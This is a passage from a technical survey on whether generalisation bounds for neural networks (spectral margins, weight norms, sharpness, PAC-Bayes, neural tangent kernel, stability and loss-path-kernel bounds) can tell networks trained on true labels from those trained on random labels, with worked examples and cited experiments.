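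R_A is the spectral complexity of a network with L layers and weight matrices A₁, …, A_L:

$$R_A = \left(\rho_1 s_1\cdots\rho_L s_L\right)\left(r_1^{2/3}+\cdots+r_L^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}$$

- s_i is the spectral norm of A_i, the largest factor by which layer i's matrix can stretch a vector.
- ρ_i is the largest factor by which the layer's nonlinearity can stretch a difference between two inputs. For ReLUs it is 1.
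- The product over layers therefore limits how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. This limit is a Lipschitz constant.
- r_i is the ratio ‖A_iᵀ − M_iᵀ‖_{2,1}/s_i, where M_i is a reference matrix that someone fixes before seeing the data. Bartlett and colleagues use zero for AlexNet and suggest the identity matrix for residual networks.
- ‖·‖_{2,1} takes the length of each unit's vector of incoming weights, measured from the reference, and adds up these lengths.

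The second factor is large when many units in a layer have sizeable weights. If the reference matrix is zero, a 100 × 100 identity matrix has a spectral norm of 1 and a (2,1) norm of 100, so the ratio is 100. If only one unit has non-zero incoming weights, the ratio is 1.

Doubling the last layer's weights doubles both the margins and the product of spectral norms. If the reference is zero, the ratios in the second factor of R_A don't change, so R_A also doubles and R_A/γ stays the same. The bound is therefore unaffected by the growth in scale that makes raw margins hard to interpret.

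Random labels should raise R_A/γ because they force the network's scores to change sharply between nearby images. Suppose a ReLU network fits two images a distance D apart, labelled "cat" and "dog", both with margin γ. From the first image to the second, the cat score minus the dog score must fall from at least γ to at most −γ. If s is the product of the spectral norms, that difference can change by at most √2·sD, so s/γ must be at least √2/D. With true labels, very similar images usually share a class. With random labels in ten classes, two such images have different labels nine times out of ten, so the network has to fit many differently labelled pairs with a small D.

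Bartlett and colleagues compared true and random labels using AlexNet on CIFAR-10, trained with plain SGD and no regularisation. The raw margins had similar distributions for both sets of labels, but after division by R_A‖X‖/n, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. The network's Lipschitz constant closely followed the gap between training and test error, while the ordinary weight norm did not. The Lipschitz constant kept rising after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed that growth.

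The normalised margins ranked other data sets less precisely. MNIST had much larger margins than CIFAR-10, as expected for an easier task. But CIFAR-100 with correct labels had margins about as small as CIFAR-10 with random labels, even though the CIFAR-100 labels follow a rule.

### Weight norms under true and random labels

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* compared four norms in 2017, using a VGG network on subsets of CIFAR-10. The first was the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, each of which is the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights. The second was the product of the layers' spectral norms. The other two were path norms, which multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output and then add up either the absolute values or the squares of these products over all paths.

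An advantage of a path norm is that it is unaffected by a common kind of rescaling. Suppose a single ReLU unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. Multiplying the first by ten and dividing the second by ten leaves the network's output unchanged, because the unit's output is ten times larger but is multiplied by a weight a tenth as large. The path norm stays at 6, while the length of the weight vector rises from 3.6 to 20.

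The researchers scaled each norm by the margin that 95 per cent of the training images exceeded. All four scaled norms were higher for random labels than for true ones, and the difference grew with the training set. The Frobenius product and the squared path norm differed most clearly in growth, and therefore did best on the paper's two-part test. The test requires a norm to be lower with true labels and, with random labels, to grow with the training set almost in proportion to its size.

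In a second experiment, the networks were trained to fit 10,000 correctly labelled images together with a varying number of randomly labelled ones. Test error and the norms both rose with the number of random labels. A third experiment varied the size of a network trained on MNIST instead of the labels. A network with 32 hidden units could fit the training set, and test error continued to fall as the network grew. Above 128 units, however, two of the norms started to rise. A measure that rises with test error as random labels are added can therefore still fail to explain other differences in test error.

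### Flatness and distance from initialisation

A network is at a flat minimum of the training loss if small changes to its weights hardly raise the loss, and at a sharp one if they raise it a lot. PAC-Bayes bounds show how flatness can help to limit test error. They cover a random network instead of a single one. Before seeing the data, someone chooses a prior P, here a probability distribution over weights. After training, they choose a second distribution Q, called the posterior, such as the trained weights w plus random noise u. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, give the general inequality in this form, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

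$$\mathbb{E}_u[\text{test error of } w+u] \le \mathbb{E}_u[\text{training error of } w+u] + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\left(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2n/\delta)\right)}{n-1}}$$

The noisy networks' average test error is thus at most their average training error plus a term that grows with the KL divergence of Q from P, which is the average of ln(Q/P) over networks drawn from Q. If Q contains only one classifier h from a countable class, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), the same quantity as in the simpler bound with a prior. P must not depend on the training data, but Q can, so the labels enter the complexity term through Q.

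Flatness affects the first term on the right. That term equals the training error of w itself plus the average increase that the noise causes, which is called the expected sharpness. Distance from initialisation affects the second term. Let P be a Gaussian centred on the initial weights w₀, with variance σ² for each weight, and let the noise u have the same variance. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{\|w+u-w_0\|^2-\|u\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]=\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

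because the cross term between u and w − w₀ averages to zero. Random initial weights are a valid centre for P, since the computer draws them without looking at the data. Centring P on zero gives the ordinary squared weight norm instead.

Suppose the weights have moved a distance of 10, with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. If σ = 0.1, the KL divergence is 5,000 and the complexity term is about 0.90. If the minimum is flat enough to allow σ = 0.2, the divergence falls to 1,250 and the term to about 0.45. A flatter minimum tolerates more noise, so the same distance adds less to the complexity term. Random labels should make both terms worse if they require larger movements and lead to sharper minima. The theorem of Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak supports the first condition, since fitting wrong labels on clustered data takes much larger changes to the weights.

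Neyshabur and colleagues also connect flatness with margins. If the noise added to the weights changes every score by less than γ/4 with probability at least one half, a similar bound holds for the trained network itself. This bound uses the share of training margins below γ instead of the noisy training error, and a larger γ allows more noise. Because the spectral norms limit how much the noise can change the scores, this leads to another spectrally normalised margin bound. Its proof is shorter than Bartlett and colleagues', but the final version of their bound is tighter.

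Flatness alone does not separate true from random labels. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* measured sharpness as the largest increase in loss that small weight changes could cause. Large networks had sharper minima with random labels, but smaller networks had sharper minima with true ones. Sharpness also depends on the rescaling described above. After rescaling, the unit's value is ten times larger, so adding 0.1 to its outgoing weight changes the output by ten times as much.

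Expected sharpness and KL divergence worked better together. At the same expected sharpness, such as 0.05, networks trained on random labels had larger norms than those trained on true labels. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) corrects sharpness for rescaling. Its experiments varied the share of random labels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the corrected sharpness tended to be larger when networks fit random labels.

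### When random labels have larger margins

These comparisons show a correlation under ordinary training. In *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) set the margins directly to test whether margins cause good performance. They gave every image the same length and trained the network to reach chosen target scores. In some runs, they also reset each layer's Frobenius norm to a fixed value after every training step.

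They trained pairs of fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST digits, with true labels for one network in each pair and random labels for the other. Without the limits on the weights, and with a target ten times higher for random labels, they reproduced the earlier result that the network with true labels had the larger spectrally normalised margins. They then applied the limits and made the target 100 times higher for random labels than for true ones. The random-label network now had the larger normalised margins, yet its test accuracy was 10 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the true-label network.

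This result shows that a larger normalised margin is not enough to identify the network with the lower test error. It doesn't show that random labels allow larger margins than true labels when both networks are trained to maximise them, because Farhang and colleagues raised the margin target only for the random labels and left it at 1 for the true labels. The result also doesn't contradict the theorem, because a bound can be lower for the worse network as long as it is above the true error in both cases.

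In another experiment, two networks were trained on the same 500 correctly labelled digits, but one was also trained to fit 1,000 randomly labelled digits. Their normalised margins on the 500 shared digits were nearly the same, yet test accuracy was 35 per cent for the network with the random labels and 81 per cent for the other. The margins on correctly labelled images did not reflect the drop in test accuracy caused by the wrong labels.

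Farhang and colleagues also found evidence that margins affect test accuracy. Using only true labels, they varied the initial size of the weights, the target margin, or the normalised margin itself. Test accuracy rose with the normalised margin in each case, and the three curves nearly coincided. Margins may therefore affect test accuracy in a standard setting without explaining it in every setting.

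### Norms that grow with the training set

For kernel classifiers, norm bounds have a different problem, which Belkin and colleagues described in 2018. With K for the kernel, the classifier's weighted vote is f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(xᵢ, x), and its sign is the prediction. The norm of f is given by

$$\|f\|^2=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_jK(x_i,x_j)$$

The norm is small if f changes slowly between similar inputs. Suppose two training inputs have a similarity of K = 0.99, and each has a similarity of 1 to itself. If both labels are +1, the smallest squared norm that fits them exactly is 2/(1 + 0.99), or about 1. If the labels are +1 and −1, it is 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200. A single wrong label next to a correct one can therefore raise the norm itself about fourteenfold.

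Belkin and colleagues proved that label noise makes the norm grow very quickly. Their theorem covers the Gaussian kernel and inputs from a bounded region with d dimensions. It assumes that the input does not fully determine the label on some part of the region with positive probability. The classifier must fit all n labels, with a score beyond a fixed threshold t for at least a fixed share of them. Then, with high probability,

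$$\|f\| > A\,e^{B n^{1/d}}$$

for positive constants A and B that depend on t.

The proof uses a classical bound, which implies that training loss is close to expected loss for all functions with norm below R if the capacity of these functions is small compared with n. But the training loss can be zero while noise keeps the expected loss above a positive constant, so the capacity must grow at least in proportion to n. The capacity is also at most of order (ln R)^d, so ln R must grow at least like n^(1/d).

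Most norm bounds for kernels contain a term of the form ‖f‖^a/n^b. The norm's exponential growth in n^(1/d) eventually exceeds any power of n, so these bounds get worse without limit as the training set grows. But the classifiers' test error stayed close to the best possible value in the experiments described earlier. Some bounds depend only on the logarithm of the norm, but Belkin and colleagues note that these bounds do not apply to classifiers that fit the labels exactly.

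The theorem alone does not establish how large the norm is for a practical data set. In 50 dimensions, n^(1/50) only rises from 1.15 to 1.32 as n goes from a thousand to a million, and the constants are unknown. When the norm was measured on artificial data with two well-separated classes in 50 dimensions, adding 1 per cent label noise raised it more than tenfold, and it grew quickly with the number of examples. On MNIST, 1 per cent noise also raised the norm significantly, while test error rose only about as much as it would for an optimal classifier. For TIMIT, a collection of speech recordings whose labels are already uncertain, even 10 per cent added noise made little difference to the norm.

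The norm therefore changes with label corruption, but far more than test error does. Neural networks may behave differently, since deep networks have no agreed equivalent of the kernel norm.

### Learning rates and optimisers

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested whether measures for neural networks are stable under small changes to training. They compared two optimisers, SGD with momentum and Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. In one test, they trained a 50-layer residual network on 10,000 clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, sorted into two classes, and gradually corrupted the labels.

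With Adam, changing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 reversed the path norm's trend as corruption increased. With SGD, the trend also reversed, over a wider range of learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between 10,000 and 100,000 and fell as more labels became random, while at 0.1 it was close to zero and rose. Someone who tested only one learning rate could therefore conclude that harder labels need larger path norms or that they need smaller ones, depending on the rate they chose.

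Zhang and Louis also tested a standard PAC-Bayes measure based on the weight norm:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{\|w\|^2}{4\sigma^2}+\ln\frac{n}{\delta}+10}$$

| Optimiser and learning rate | Value of the measure as corruption increases |
|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | Stays at about 12 to 13 |
| Adam, 0.01 | Rises from about 3.6 to more than 4.7 |
| Adam, 0.001 | Stays around 8, with a shallow dip |

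The measure barely changes with label corruption under SGD, but it does change under Adam at the higher learning rate. Even there, switching to SGD changes it much more than randomising the labels does. All the values are far above 1, so none usefully bounds an error rate. A version based on distance from the initial weights rises strongly with corruption under Adam but only mildly under SGD.

The weight-norm version also gave nearly the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although their test errors differed clearly. It therefore does poorly on both parts of Valle-Pérez and Louis's data-complexity criterion, which is that a measure should reflect differences between data sets as well as label corruption. A different PAC-Bayes bound, based on functions instead of trained weights, reflected both.

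Part of the problem is that weights can grow without changing what a network computes. Many modern networks contain normalisation layers that cancel the effect of changing the overall size of the weights. Zhang and Louis prove that, for a network whose output never depends on this size, a steadily increasing learning rate with suitable weight decay (a pull towards smaller weights) gives the same predictions at every step as a fixed learning rate, while the weights keep growing. If they grow by 0.01 per cent per step, they are about 22,000 times larger after 100,000 steps. Any measure that depends on their raw size then changes greatly even though test error is the same.

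Stability alone doesn't make a measure useful either. The most stable measure in the audit was the number of weights, which doesn't depend on the labels.

### Replies from defenders of these measures

One reply is that a measure should depend on the optimiser, because different optimisers can select networks with different test errors. Zhang and Louis accept this where the predictions change, but they object when a measure changes a lot while the predictions or test error hardly change.

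One could also reply that better versions of these measures avoid many of these failures. For margins, one can use the whole distribution instead of the smallest value or the average. Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) show in *The Missing Margin* why this matters for label corruption. They measured an image's margin as the shortest distance it must move before the prediction changes, which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. They corrupted 20 per cent of the labels on MNIST and 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, and measured only images whose training labels the network had fitted.

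Mislabelled images had much smaller margins than correctly labelled ones in the same network. The correctly labelled images also had smaller margins than they did in networks trained without wrong labels. This fits the earlier argument about distances, because a mislabelled image often lies close to correctly labelled ones and the boundary has to pass between them. Theunissen and colleagues also replaced some training images with random noise. The noise images had small margins too, but they barely affected test error or the margins of the other images. An average margin can fall for reasons unrelated to test error, so comparisons work best between networks that fit the same training examples.

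Rescaling-invariant sharpness and distance from initialisation are further improvements. Zhang and Louis reply that they also tested normalised and reference-based measures and still found reversals when they changed the optimiser or learning rate.

In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend using sharpness and complexity together. Jiang and others had earlier tested two formulas that combine sharpness and weight norm, and found only weak rank correlations with the generalisation gap (0.360 and 0.398). Cheng and colleagues suspected that the correlations were weak because of the formulas, so they kept the two quantities separate. They looked at pairs of networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and counted how often that network had the larger gap. If the two measures were uninformative, this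 would happen about half the time.

For an 18-layer residual network without normalisation layers, the weight norm and the usual sharpness, which considers only tiny weight changes, were wrong in 49.5 per cent of these comparisons. When sharpness was measured using random changes of about half of each weight's size, the figure fell to 3.4 per cent, but it was 29.9 per cent when the researchers pooled four kinds of network. Replacing the weight norm with the overall size of the network's scores on a fixed set of images reduced the pooled figure to 2.1 per cent. The size of the scores does not depend on how the weights represent the function. Path and spectral norms were less consistent, and no combination worked well for a wide residual network without normalisation layers.

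Part of this success may come from how Cheng and colleagues define the gap, which is test loss minus training loss rather than a difference in error rates. A network that makes the same mistakes with larger scores usually has a higher test loss, so a measure of score size could predict the loss gap without predicting the number of mistakes. All their networks were also trained on the original labels. The results therefore support using sharpness and complexity together to compare networks trained on the same data, but do not test whether the pair can track label corruption.

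## Can the difficulty of fitting the labels bound the test error?

Wrong labels are harder to fit than correct ones. Zhang and colleagues' networks needed more training as corruption rose, and Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak proved that on clustered data the weights also have to move much further. Several generalisation bounds use a measure of this difficulty as their complexity term. For very wide networks, one can compute such a measure from the inputs and labels before training starts. Other bounds use measures taken along the path the weights follow during training. Most of these measures rise with label corruption, but many of the resulting bounds are vacuous, and others hold only under conditions that ordinary training doesn't meet.

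### The neural tangent kernel

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, study a network with one hidden layer of m ReLUs:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r \max\{w_r^\top x,\, 0\}$$

Every input has length 1. The incoming weights w_r start at small random values, and gradient descent adjusts them to reduce the squared error on the training set. The output weights a_r are random signs that stay fixed.

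Let uᵢ be the current prediction on training input xᵢ, and let gᵢ be the vector of its derivatives with respect to all the trained weights. A gradient step of size τ changes the weights by −τ Σⱼ(uⱼ − yⱼ)gⱼ. If the step is small, the prediction uᵢ then changes by about

$$-\tau\sum_{j=1}^{n} H_{ij}\,(u_j-y_j), \qquad H_{ij}=g_i^\top g_j$$

The number H_ij measures how much a step that fits example j also changes the prediction on example i. The function that gives this number for any two inputs is the neural tangent kernel, and H is the matrix of its values on the training set. (In earlier sections, H stood for the model class.)

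For this network, H_ij is the product of xᵢᵀxⱼ and the share of hidden units that are active on both inputs. Before training, each unit's weights point in a random direction. Such a unit is active on both inputs with probability (π − θ)/2π, where θ is the angle between them. In a very wide layer the share is close to this probability, so

$$H_{ij} = x_i^\top x_j\;\frac{\pi-\theta_{ij}}{2\pi}$$

Every diagonal entry is 1/2, and perpendicular inputs have the value 0. The labels don't appear in H.

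Training can switch units on or off, which would change H. But in a wider layer each unit has to contribute less, and the distance its weights move shrinks like 1/√m. With enough units, H barely changes, and the network's predictions stay close to those of a kernel method with a fixed kernel.

### How fast and how far the weights move

The starting predictions are close to zero, so the vector of errors is initially the label vector y itself. Each step multiplies it by I − τH, where I is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of H is a pattern over the training examples that this multiplication only rescales. With eigenvectors vᵢ of length 1 and eigenvalues λᵢ, the squared length of the error vector after k steps is approximately

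$$\|y-u(k)\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-\tau\lambda_i)^{2k}\,(v_i^\top y)^2$$

Gradient descent fits the part of the labels that lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues much faster than the part that lies along eigenvectors with small ones.

The same calculation gives the distance that the weights travel. Let G be the matrix with columns g₁, …, gₙ, so that GᵀG = H. After k steps, the next step moves the weights by τG(I − τH)ᵏy. The sum over all steps is a geometric series, and the total movement is GH⁻¹y. Its squared length is

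$$y^\top H^{-1}G^\top G H^{-1}y = y^\top H^{-1}y = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(v_i^\top y)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

This is also the squared kernel norm from the previous section, computed with the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the labels lie along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

As an example, two similar inputs could have a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are 1.8, for the pattern with equal labels, and 0.2, for the pattern with opposite labels. The table uses a step size of 0.5.

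| Labels | Eigenvalue | Error left after one step | Steps until 1% of the error is left | yᵀH⁻¹y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 1.8 | 10% | 2 | 1.1 |
| +1 and −1 | 0.2 | 90% | 44 | 10 |

The inputs and the matrix are the same in both rows, so the ninefold difference in the last column comes from the labels alone. In the actual network, two inputs about 23 degrees apart have a matrix whose entries are half as large, so both values of yᵀH⁻¹y double and their ratio stays the same.

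### From distance to a bound

Arora and colleagues turn this distance into a bound by grouping networks according to how far their weights are from the starting point. Networks within a distance B have a Rademacher complexity of about B/√(2n), whatever the labels are. The labels determine how large B must be for the group to include the trained network. The bound adds twice the complexity to the training loss, which is zero. Since B² is about yᵀH⁻¹y, the result is

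$$\text{test loss} \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{n}} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(n/(\lambda_0\delta))}{n}}\right)$$

where λ₀ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ for losses between 0 and 1 that never change faster than the prediction. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the same expression bounds the test error. As with the norm bounds in the previous section, the floor on label-independent measures doesn't apply to groups that are too small to fit random labels.

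For some simple rules, yᵀH⁻¹y stays below a fixed limit however many training examples there are. Arora and colleagues prove that if each training label is (βᵀx)^q, where β has length 1 and q is 1 or an even number, the square root of yᵀH⁻¹y is at most 3q. With 10,000 examples, the leading term of the bound is then at most 0.042 for a linear rule (q = 1) and 0.17 for a fourth power (q = 4).

They also computed H for two classes of MNIST images and two classes of CIFAR images. The eigenvalues fell steeply. The true labels lay mostly along the leading eigenvectors, whereas random labels had components of similar size along all the eigenvectors. Gradient descent fitted the true labels faster than the random ones, as the formula predicts. It was extremely slow to fit a third set of labels, which they built from the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

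In a second experiment, they replaced a growing share of the true labels with random ones and trained each network to convergence. As the share of random labels grew, the leading term rose in almost the same way as the test error.

### How quickly the bound becomes vacuous

A matching trend doesn't make the bound tight. The average effect of uniform corruption on yᵀH⁻¹y has a simple formula. Let c be the vector of correct labels, and redraw each label with probability p. The product of two different labels then averages (1 − p)² times its original value, while the square of each label is always 1. The average is therefore

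$$\mathbb{E}\left[y^\top H^{-1}y\right] = (1-p)^2\,c^\top H^{-1}c + p(2-p)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\lambda_i}$$

The diagonal entries of H are all 1/2, so its eigenvalues add up to n/2 and their reciprocals add up to at least 2n. The square of the leading term is therefore at least 4p(2 − p) on average, even if the correct labels contribute nothing. The table shows the square root of this lower bound.

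| Corruption level p | Lowest possible noisy test error | Leading term is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The leading term typically exceeds 0.5, the error of a coin toss, once p is above about 0.03, at which point fewer than 2 per cent of the labels are wrong. More data doesn't reduce this term, because n cancels. The bound can therefore guarantee a low error for clean labels that follow a simple rule, but it is almost uninformative for networks that fit a moderate share of wrong labels.

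Cao and Gu (2019) extended the approach to networks of any depth trained by SGD. According to Valle-Pérez and Louis, Cao and Gu's bound is tighter because it replaces H with the full neural tangent kernel matrix. On MNIST the bound rose with label corruption, and its dominant term was below 1, though already close to 1 above 20 per cent corruption. The bound hardly depends on width, which agrees with experiments on wide networks, but it grows with depth.

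The assumptions are also far from practice. Arora and colleagues' theorem on training speed requires a width of order n⁷, multiplied by further large factors, and n⁷ is already 10²¹ for 1,000 examples. The step size can be at most of order λ₀/n². These requirements come from the proof, but smaller networks may well behave similarly.

A more basic limitation is that a network with a constant H never learns new features. It only combines the features that its random starting weights provide. In practical networks the weights can move far from their starting values, and the kernel changes with them. A bound for such networks must account for what happens during training.

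### Stability on the actual data

Uniform stability ignores the labels because it takes the worst case over all training sets. Data-dependent stability instead averages over training sets drawn from the actual distribution, so the labels can affect it. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017) used this idea to bound the average generalisation gap of SGD. For smooth convex losses, Valle-Pérez and Louis give the bound as a constant times

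$$\sqrt{c\,(R_1-R^*)}\;\frac{T^{1/4}}{n} + c\,\sigma\,\frac{\sqrt T}{n}$$

Here R₁ is the expected loss at the starting weights, R* is the lowest expected loss in the model class, and T is the number of steps. The constant c depends on the step size, and σ reflects how much the gradients vary between examples.

Label corruption can lower the first term and raise the second. The first term falls because R* rises as the labels get noisier, while an untrained network's loss stays about the same. The second term can rise because noisy labels tend to make the gradients more varied. The theorem also applies only to a single pass through the data. SGD uses each example once and has little opportunity to memorise it, so the result doesn't cover the interpolating networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

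Valle-Pérez and Louis describe Kuzborskij and Lampert's measured values as remarkably tight, but *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) casts doubt on this. It reports that a numerically estimated version of the bound "consistently violates soundness" on a small artificial problem with two crescent-shaped classes, meaning that the estimate was repeatedly too low to be a valid upper bound. The theorem may still be correct, since replacing the quantities in it with estimates can produce wrong values.

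Their own method avoids such estimates. During training, it tracks a range for each weight that is guaranteed to contain the weight's value if up to k training examples were replaced. It then computes how much the loss could change within those ranges. Its bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other rigorous ones, but they loosen in deeper networks and over longer training because the ranges widen. The main experiments cover small networks and classifiers on top of larger pretrained models, and they don't vary the label noise.

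Zhou and colleagues (2019) extended data-dependent stability to several passes through the data. Valle-Pérez and Louis report that the resulting bound followed the true error as label corruption varied on three data sets. However, the bound grows with the logarithm of training time, even though test error usually levels off.

### Adding noise to the training steps

Information-theoretic bounds limit the gap by how much the trained weights reveal about each training example. If they reveal little about an example, the network should do about as well on it as on a new one. In the basic version, the average gap is at most

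$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{I(W;Z_i)}$$

I(W; Zᵢ) is the mutual information between the final weights and the i-th example, including its label. The constant σ limits the spread of the loss and can be 1/2 for error rates.

Nobody can compute this information directly without knowing the data distribution. One solution is to add random noise to every training step, which hides part of each example's influence on the weights. This noise is separate from any noise in the labels. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* derives a bound for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is SGD with Gaussian noise added at each step. If the algorithm divides the training set into fixed batches of b examples, the average gap is at most

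$$\frac{\sqrt{2b}\,\sigma}{2n}\sum_{\text{batches}}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{steps}}\frac{\text{step size}\times\text{gradient variance}}{\text{temperature}}}$$

The inner sum covers the steps that use a given batch. The temperature sets the amount of added noise. The gradient variance measures how much a batch's gradient depends on which examples are in it. If every possible batch gave the same gradient, the step would reveal nothing about the examples. Random labels should increase the variance, because similar images with different labels give gradients that point in different directions.

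The researchers trained networks on 5,000 examples each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with 0, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the labels changed, until the networks fitted all the labels. By the last epoch, both the bound and the measured gap were larger when more labels had been changed. Their curves also had similar shapes over time, and both flattened towards the end, when the networks fitted the labels and the gradient variance became negligible.

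The bound's values were far too high. In a related experiment on network width, the researchers multiplied the bound by between 0.0007 and 0.0009 to compare it with the gap, so the unscaled bound was more than a thousand times larger than the plotted one. Both the bound and the gap fell as the networks became wider, whereas VC dimension grows with width.

They also compared 27 networks that differed in learning rate, width and depth. The rank correlation between the bound and the gap was 0.50 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, so the bound ordered about three quarters of the pairs of networks correctly. A stricter test measures how much information the bound gives about the gap beyond what the training settings already provide. On a scale from 0 to 1, the bound scored 0.34 on MNIST and 0.25 on CIFAR-10.

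The bound depends on the labels because it uses the gradient variance. Earlier bounds for the same algorithm used the largest gradient that any weights and any example could produce. This maximum depends on the network's architecture and is the same for true and random labels. A bound can therefore describe the training algorithm in detail without depending on the labels.

The bound also depends on the added noise. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the temperature, so a hundredfold drop in temperature raises the bound tenfold if the gradients stay the same. Without added noise the bound is infinite, so it doesn't apply to ordinary SGD.

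The stability-based bounds that Leroux and colleagues survey don't need an information term, but they shrink slowly as the training set grows. If the stability constant falls like 1/n, its contribution to the bound falls only like 1/n^(1/3). A thousand times more data reduces that contribution by a factor of 10, compared with about 32 for a term that falls like 1/√n. The stability assumption, like uniform stability, is also hard to satisfy for a network that memorises.

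### The loss path kernel

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, need neither added noise nor a fixed kernel. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let w(t) be the weights at time t, and let ℓ(w, z) be the loss on a labelled example z. The loss path kernel of two examples is

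$$K_T(z,z')=\int_0^T \nabla\ell(w(t),z)^\top\,\nabla\ell(w(t),z')\,dt$$

This kernel is large for two examples if they push the weights in the same direction for much of training. It compares the gradients of their losses, which depend on the labels, whereas the neural tangent kernel compares the gradients of their predictions.

The kernel determines how training changes the loss on any example z, including a new one:

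$$\ell(w(T),z)=\ell(w(0),z)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_T(z,z_i)$$

The formula follows from the definition of gradient flow. At each moment the weights move against the average training gradient, so the loss on z falls at a rate equal to the average inner product of its gradient with the gradients of the training examples' losses. Adding up these rates over time gives the kernel.

The trained network's loss therefore has the form of a kernel classifier's score, so a kernel version of the Rademacher bound applies. The bound depends on the size of the kernel's diagonal and the norm of the function. The squared norm is the average of K_T over all pairs of training examples, which equals the squared length of the average gradient, integrated over training time. Under gradient flow, the training loss falls at a rate equal to that squared length, so the squared norm equals the total fall in training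 loss. Chen and colleagues assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1, so the norm can't exceed 1. By contrast, the kernel norms that Belkin and colleagues studied grow quickly when the labels are noisy.

The main term of the bound on the generalisation gap is

$$\Gamma = 2\sqrt{\frac{(\text{fall in training loss})\times Q}{n}}$$

where Q is the squared length of an example's gradient, added up over training and averaged over the training examples. Suppose there are 4,000 examples, the training loss falls by 0.7, and Q is 100. Then Γ is 0.26. If wrong labels keep the gradients large for longer and Q rises to 1,000, Γ becomes 0.84.

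In the main experiment, a two-layer network with 400 hidden units learned to tell cats from dogs using 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. Γ closely followed the gap between test and training loss, rising early in training and then levelling off. For the same trained network, Bartlett and colleagues' margin bound was 12,557, much larger than Γ. When Chen and colleagues replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, Γ and the gap rose together. A version of Γ for SGD also followed the gap for an 18-layer residual network trained on all of CIFAR-10.

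Besides Γ, the full bound includes a standard term of order √(ln n / n) and a remainder that depends on the training time T, roughly the number of steps times the step size. The remainder arises because the proof has to compare the observed path with the paths that other training sets would produce. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, these paths can separate exponentially fast in the worst case.

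| Training time T | Order of the remainder, non-convex loss |
|---|---|
| Fixed as n grows | n^(−3/4) |
| Proportional to ln √n | n^(−1/2) |
| Proportional to √n | n^(−1/4) |
| Proportional to n | Does not shrink |

The first two rows also leave out logarithmic factors. For the SGD version, the remainder grows like T/√n up to logarithms. A plot of Γ alone therefore gives no guarantee for a network that trains for a long time, and networks usually need longer to fit wrong labels. The theorem also requires the gradients to change smoothly with the weights. ReLU networks don't meet this condition, and the main experiment used a smooth alternative to the ReLU.

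Chen and colleagues suggest using Γ to decide when to stop training without test data. This would help people who train on noisy labels, since stopping early avoids much of the damage. But Γ never falls under gradient flow, because neither the total fall in training loss nor Q can decrease. To choose a stopping time, one would have to add Γ to the training loss and find when the sum is lowest.

For a fixed kernel with matrix H, the bound agrees closely with that of Arora and colleagues. If the labels are +1 and −1 and the predictions start at zero, Γ is at most √(yᵀH⁻¹y/(2n)), which is exactly half of their leading term. Chen and colleagues also give a simpler formula for very wide networks, which uses only the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue and the size of the initial errors. If the predictions start at zero, the initial errors have the same total size for every labelling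 with +1 and −1, so this version of the bound no longer depends on the labels.

The advantage of following the path is clearest when the network has to discover a feature. Chen and colleagues consider a rule that depends on only one direction in a d-dimensional input. The rule is a sum of standard polynomials with overall degree q, and its lowest-degree non-constant term has degree s. With a particular two-stage training method, Γ becomes small with about d^(s/2+2) examples, up to logarithmic factors, while a fixed kernel needs about d^q.

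With d = 100, s = 2 and q = 6, the bound needs about a million examples and the fixed kernel about a trillion. For a purely quadratic rule, s and q are both 2, so the bound still needs about a million examples but the fixed kernel needs only about ten thousand. Feature learning improves this guarantee only if the rule contains polynomials of high enough degree.

### Effort as an explanation

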